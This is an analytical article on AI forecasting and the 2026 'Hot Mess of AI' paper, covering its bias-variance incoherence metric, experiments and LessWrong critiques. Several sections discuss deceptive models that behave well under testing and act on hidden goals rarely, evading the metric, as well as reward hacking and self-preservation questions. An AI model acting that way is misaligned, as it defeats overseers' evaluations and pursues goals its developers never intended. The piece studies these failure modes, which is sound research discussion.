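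The talk relied heavily on data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR records how long people take to complete software tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 that length was doubling about every seven months. Sohl-Dickstein extrapolated this trend and expected models to manage a full day's work, with a 50% chance of success, in early 2027.

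This was too cautious. By March 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR updated its results in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that rate, task length grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold when it doubles every seven months.

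The exact lengths are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time barely changed. Dividing a 40-hour week by 2.3 still leaves about 17 hours, well over a day's work.

He also thought models would quite likely solve open theoretical problems in mathematics within about six months. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

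He had less support for describing METR's tasks as a day of "intellectual labor" in general. A listener asked whether good benchmark results might fail to reflect useful ability. Sohl-Dickstein answered that it would be strange for a crucial ability to exist that nobody could test. METR's November update included tests of one crucial ability, judgement, and the models did poorly. The models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

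This makes it harder to accept his view that the definition of AGI hardly matters. He compared defining AGI to asking which early aeroplane first counted as flying, a question that seems silly now. But a forecast needs a definition, and a model that can do a week of programming but can't design a useful evaluation would count as AGI only under some definitions.

In 2023, other researchers expected a longer wait. In the talk, Sohl-Dickstein showed a survey from that year in which contributors to the major AI conferences gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2045. That was 13 years earlier than the date from the 2022 survey, and he suspected that respondents to a new survey would give a date in the early 2030s.

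## The 2026 study of how AI models fail

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, which came out in January 2026 with Sohl-Dickstein as last author, Hägele and colleagues tested the hot mess theory using the measures he had suggested, bias and variance. They wanted to know how much of a model's failure looks like steady pursuit of a wrong goal and how much looks like a mess. They did the research in summer 2025 through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so "frontier" in the paper refers to models of that summer.

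### How the metric works

The method needs a task with a known right answer, which a model attempts many times. Bias is the part of the error that repeats on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, over a whole set of questions:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

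The measure runs from 0, when all errors are consistent, to 1, when all are inconsistent. To measure bias and variance, Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and changed the random seed and, on some tests, the worked examples in the prompt. Textbooks usually define bias and variance over many retrainings of a model.

Four numbers can represent each answer to a question with four options, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. Bias² is the squared distance from the model's average answer to the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual answers from the model's average answer. If the model is right 40% of the time and picks each wrong option 20% of the time, its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Bias² is then $0.6^2 + 3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.48$. Each wrong answer has a squared error of 2, so the average squared error is $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$.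 Subtracting bias² leaves a variance of 0.72.

| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Right 40% of the time, each wrong option 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Right 90% of the time, one wrong option 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The model in the bottom row makes far fewer errors than the one above it, but its error-incoherence is higher. It makes the same mistake every time it goes wrong, which most people would call consistent. Its score is high because switching between the right answer and a wrong one counts as variance. On a single question, a model that makes the same mistake a fraction $p$ of the time scores $1-p$, so a model that did the same harmful thing in one run out of a hundred would score 0.99.

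Two models that are both right 90% of the time can score very differently on this metric. A model that always gives the same wrong answers to the same tenth of the questions scores 0, while one that fails each question in a tenth of its runs scores about 0.9. Running the model again will usually fix a mistake in the second case, but never in the first.

For the multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the metric based on probabilities. They asked the frontier models how likely each option was to be correct, which let a model express doubt instead of guessing. If $y$ is the right answer, $f$ the probabilities from one run and $\bar f$ a kind of average over runs, the error splits like this:

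$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CE}(y, f)] = D_{KL}(y\,\|\,\bar f) + \mathbb{E}[D_{KL}(\bar f\,\|\,f)]$$

CE, the cross-entropy, is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The two terms on the right replace bias² and variance. Squared error and right-or-wrong scoring gave similar results.

### The everyday meaning of "incoherence"

The first version of the paper called this ratio simply "incoherence". On 4 February 2026 the LessWrong user RobertM objected to that in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. In ordinary English an incoherent agent is confused or self-defeating, and RobertM thought the paper and its publicity switched between that meaning and the technical one. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, because nearly all of its tiny error is variance. RobertM asked why that should reassure anyone that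 the model won't coherently pursue goals against human interests.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in. If such a model pursued a goal it was not trained to pursue, the goal would not stay the same across copies or over time. But one of the study's authors had already conceded, in a reply to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that the study measured only "cross-sample error-consistency". It did not measure whether the errors within a single run are consistent with each other. This is a problem for the claim about time, because an agent that picked a new harmful goal at the start of each run and pursued it competently to the end would score as incoherent but be dangerous in every run.

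A commenter on the same critique doubted that such an agent could exist for long, because if it loses track of its goal between runs, it may also lose track from one day to the next and end up flailing. That is a reasonable guess about an agent with poor memory, but the study did not test it. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is random. A good rock-paper-scissors player varies their moves on purpose, so variation in behaviour need not be a failure. This matters less for the study's own tests, which have fixed right answers, than for applying the metric to open-ended behaviour.

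Hägele and colleagues revised both the paper and Anthropic's blog post about it. In the older abstract, which is still on the ICLR website, they write that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. In the revised abstract, they write that the models' failures become more incoherent. In the blog post, "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" became "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent". Sohl-Dickstein called parts of the original post sloppy, said it was his fault and apologised. He did not back down on the paper, and the revised abstract still includes the prediction that future AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

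### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, Alibaba's family of openly available models. The tests were GPQA (hard science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing real software) and a set of questions about AI risk, including some about self-preservation. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For SWE-bench, they recorded which of the software's automatic checks each repair passed and measured how far it was from passing them all.

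The researchers sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them, or by how many actions it took, and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence rose with length for every model and task. They also asked the safety questions without answer options. These versions had no right answer to measure bias against, so the researchers measured only how much the replies varied in meaning, which also rose with length. When asked about someone disconnecting it, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run.

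Models also reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. The team divided the runs on each question at the median length. The shorter and longer runs were about equally accurate, but the longer ones had substantially higher error-incoherence, which rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, suggests a different one. A short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can make almost any option look plausible. The effect would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. The practical prediction could still hold, because a model that reasons at length would still reach different answers on different runs.

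I think it would be a more serious mistake to conclude from the result that long reasoning causes inconsistency. When the team deliberately gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect that a larger budget helps models backtrack and correct mistakes. Perhaps a model that is already switching between answers takes longer to finish.

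Averaging several answers helped more. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. In the 40% example above, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.18 and error-incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.27. But an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email usually cannot undo that and average several attempts.

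### Larger models

The hot mess theory is about intelligence, so the effect of model size is more relevant to it than the effect of reasoning length. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they became more accurate on all groups of MMLU questions. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but errors on the hardest questions stayed about as inconsistent or became more so, a trend Hägele and colleagues describe as noisy.

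The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM called this selective, because in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or rose with size. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. RobertM first wrote that coherence rose in almost every experiment, but softened this claim after a commenter objected.

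Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings in the paper's summary chart show a robust link between intelligence and incoherent errors. But one of those two is the 2023 opinion survey, and the other is an artificial task with purpose-built models. The third setting, the only one that measured real language models, gave mixed results. RobertM was right about the emphasis, but the data support Sohl-Dickstein's more modest conclusion that greater intelligence does not reliably make errors more consistent on a fixed task.

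### Training a model to imitate an optimizer

For the artificial task, Hägele and colleagues wrote an ordinary optimizer that moves downhill on a bowl-shaped function:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^\top A\,(x-b)$$

The lowest point is $b$. The matrix $A$ makes the bowl curve fifty times more sharply in one direction than in another, which makes the descent difficult. The team recorded many of the optimizer's paths and trained transformers of various sizes to predict each step, with all numbers written as digits. Then they had each transformer generate its own path down, starting each step from the point it had just predicted.

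Error-incoherence rose as the paths went on. Larger transformers had less bias and variance, but bias fell much faster. The team concluded that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

RobertM objected that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias from a lack of propensity. A small transformer that gets stuck halfway down the bowl has a large bias, but it is not trying to reach some other point. Sohl-Dickstein said he found the distinction confusing, since a lack of ability could itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. But the distinction matters here because every training example pointed to the correct minimum, so the transformers had no competing goal to learn. The experiment shows that a model's ability to pursue a target steadily can lag behind its knowledge of the target, but not how often a model would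 learn the wrong target if the training data allowed for several.

### The argument from dynamical systems

The study did not investigate why error-incoherence rises, but Hägele and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to expect it. One is that small random errors accumulate over a long run unless something corrects them. If each step adds an independent error with variance 0.01, the total variance after 100 steps is 1. If the agent also halves its existing deviation at every step, the variance never exceeds about 0.013. Long tasks are therefore a problem mainly for agents that cannot notice and correct their mistakes.

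*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a LessWrong post, proposes a more specific cause. Its author thinks models mostly fail because they lose track of instructions or warnings from much earlier in the run. One could test this by repeating the relevant information just before the decision and seeing whether the failure disappears. The post has no data, but the experiment would be worth doing because a model that forgets its instructions needs a different remedy from one that remembers them and acts badly anyway.

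The other reason is that a language model is a dynamical system and has to learn to act as an optimizer. Hägele and colleagues write that systems that optimize one fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. A line across a square has measure zero because it has no area, so a point dropped at random in the square has no chance of landing on it.

RobertM considered this argument vacuous and quoted an answer from Claude Opus 4.5. Claude wrote that systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both because training does not choose systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein agreed with Claude and said this was the point, since developers have to work hard for every interesting property. That makes the argument true but much less useful, because having the right goal is also an interesting property with measure zero. The hot mess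 theory requires that it be harder to make a model a steady optimizer than to give it the goals its developers intended, and the argument gives no reason to think so.

When RobertM pointed to the AI companies' work on long, difficult tasks, Sohl-Dickstein replied that this work reduces total error but puts no meaningful pressure on the split between bias and variance. But companies can change that split without aiming to. If variance is what stops agents from finishing long tasks, as the study suggests, companies that want their agents to finish will work on variance first. Bias would then make up a larger share of the remaining error.

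### Deceptive models and superintelligence

A deceptive model would behave well during tests so that it could pursue its own goal later. RobertM complained that the paper basically assumes such models don't exist. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, because a deceptive model consistently achieves an outcome that people do not want, so its failures count as bias. This is correct if the measurements include times when the model acts on its goal, but a test where it behaves perfectly contains no harmful action to measure. RobertM added in the comments that such a model could look "incoherent" but friendly throughout testing, because its only visible errors would be ordinary mistakes. If it acted on its goal only rarely, its incoherence score would be close to 1, like that of the model above that did the same harmful thing once in a hundred runs.

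They also disagreed about whether researchers can learn anything about superintelligence from small models. RobertM thought the optimizer experiment provided almost no evidence. Sohl-Dickstein argued that current progress in AI rests on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's size and its loss, and that these often hold from toy systems up to intelligent ones. He expects such measurements to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

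He has a point about thought experiments, but the scaling laws that made this approach famous describe a loss that falls steadily, whereas the trend in error-incoherence changes direction with the difficulty of the question. A question that is hard for a 32-billion-parameter model may be easy for its successor, and on easy questions errors became more consistent as models grew. The hot mess prediction therefore depends on people continuing to give AI tasks near the limit of its ability. They probably will, but they will also give it many easier tasks where a mistake could be catastrophic. The author who conceded that "coherence" was a confusing term also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

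### Two kinds of bias

Even if the prediction is right, it covers only some of the ways in which AI could consistently do the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first part is the average gap between what the model does and what its training objective rewards. A model would have this problem if it learned to pursue fame when its training rewarded accurate answers. The second part is the gap between the training objective and what the developers wanted, as when a model learns to write flattering answers because its training rewarded user approval. This second gap leads to reward hacking, where a model scores well on the training objective without doing what the developers meant it to encourage.

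Better training can shrink variance and the first kind of bias, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen objective. Suppose a model starts with a variance of 0.84, 0.3 of the first kind of bias and 0.1 of the second. Bias² is $0.4^2 = 0.16$, so error-incoherence is 0.84. If a much better model has a variance of 0.001, none of the first kind of bias and still 0.1 of the second, bias² is 0.01 and error-incoherence falls to about 0.09. Almost all the remaining error then comes from the model consistently pursuing the wrong objective.

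Sohl-Dickstein and his coauthors believe that their tasks involved no meaningful mistake in the objective, since they wanted exactly what the tasks called for, a correct answer or a working program. They worry that the second kind of bias would dominate where the objective is poor, and they conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals deserves relatively more attention. This greatly limits how reassuring the study's findings are. The paperclip machine does exactly what its owner asked for, so its failure belongs to the second kind, as do the failures of the proxies in Sohl-Dickstein's essay on Goodhart's law. The study bears mainly on the fear that a model will acquire a goal nobody trained it to have.
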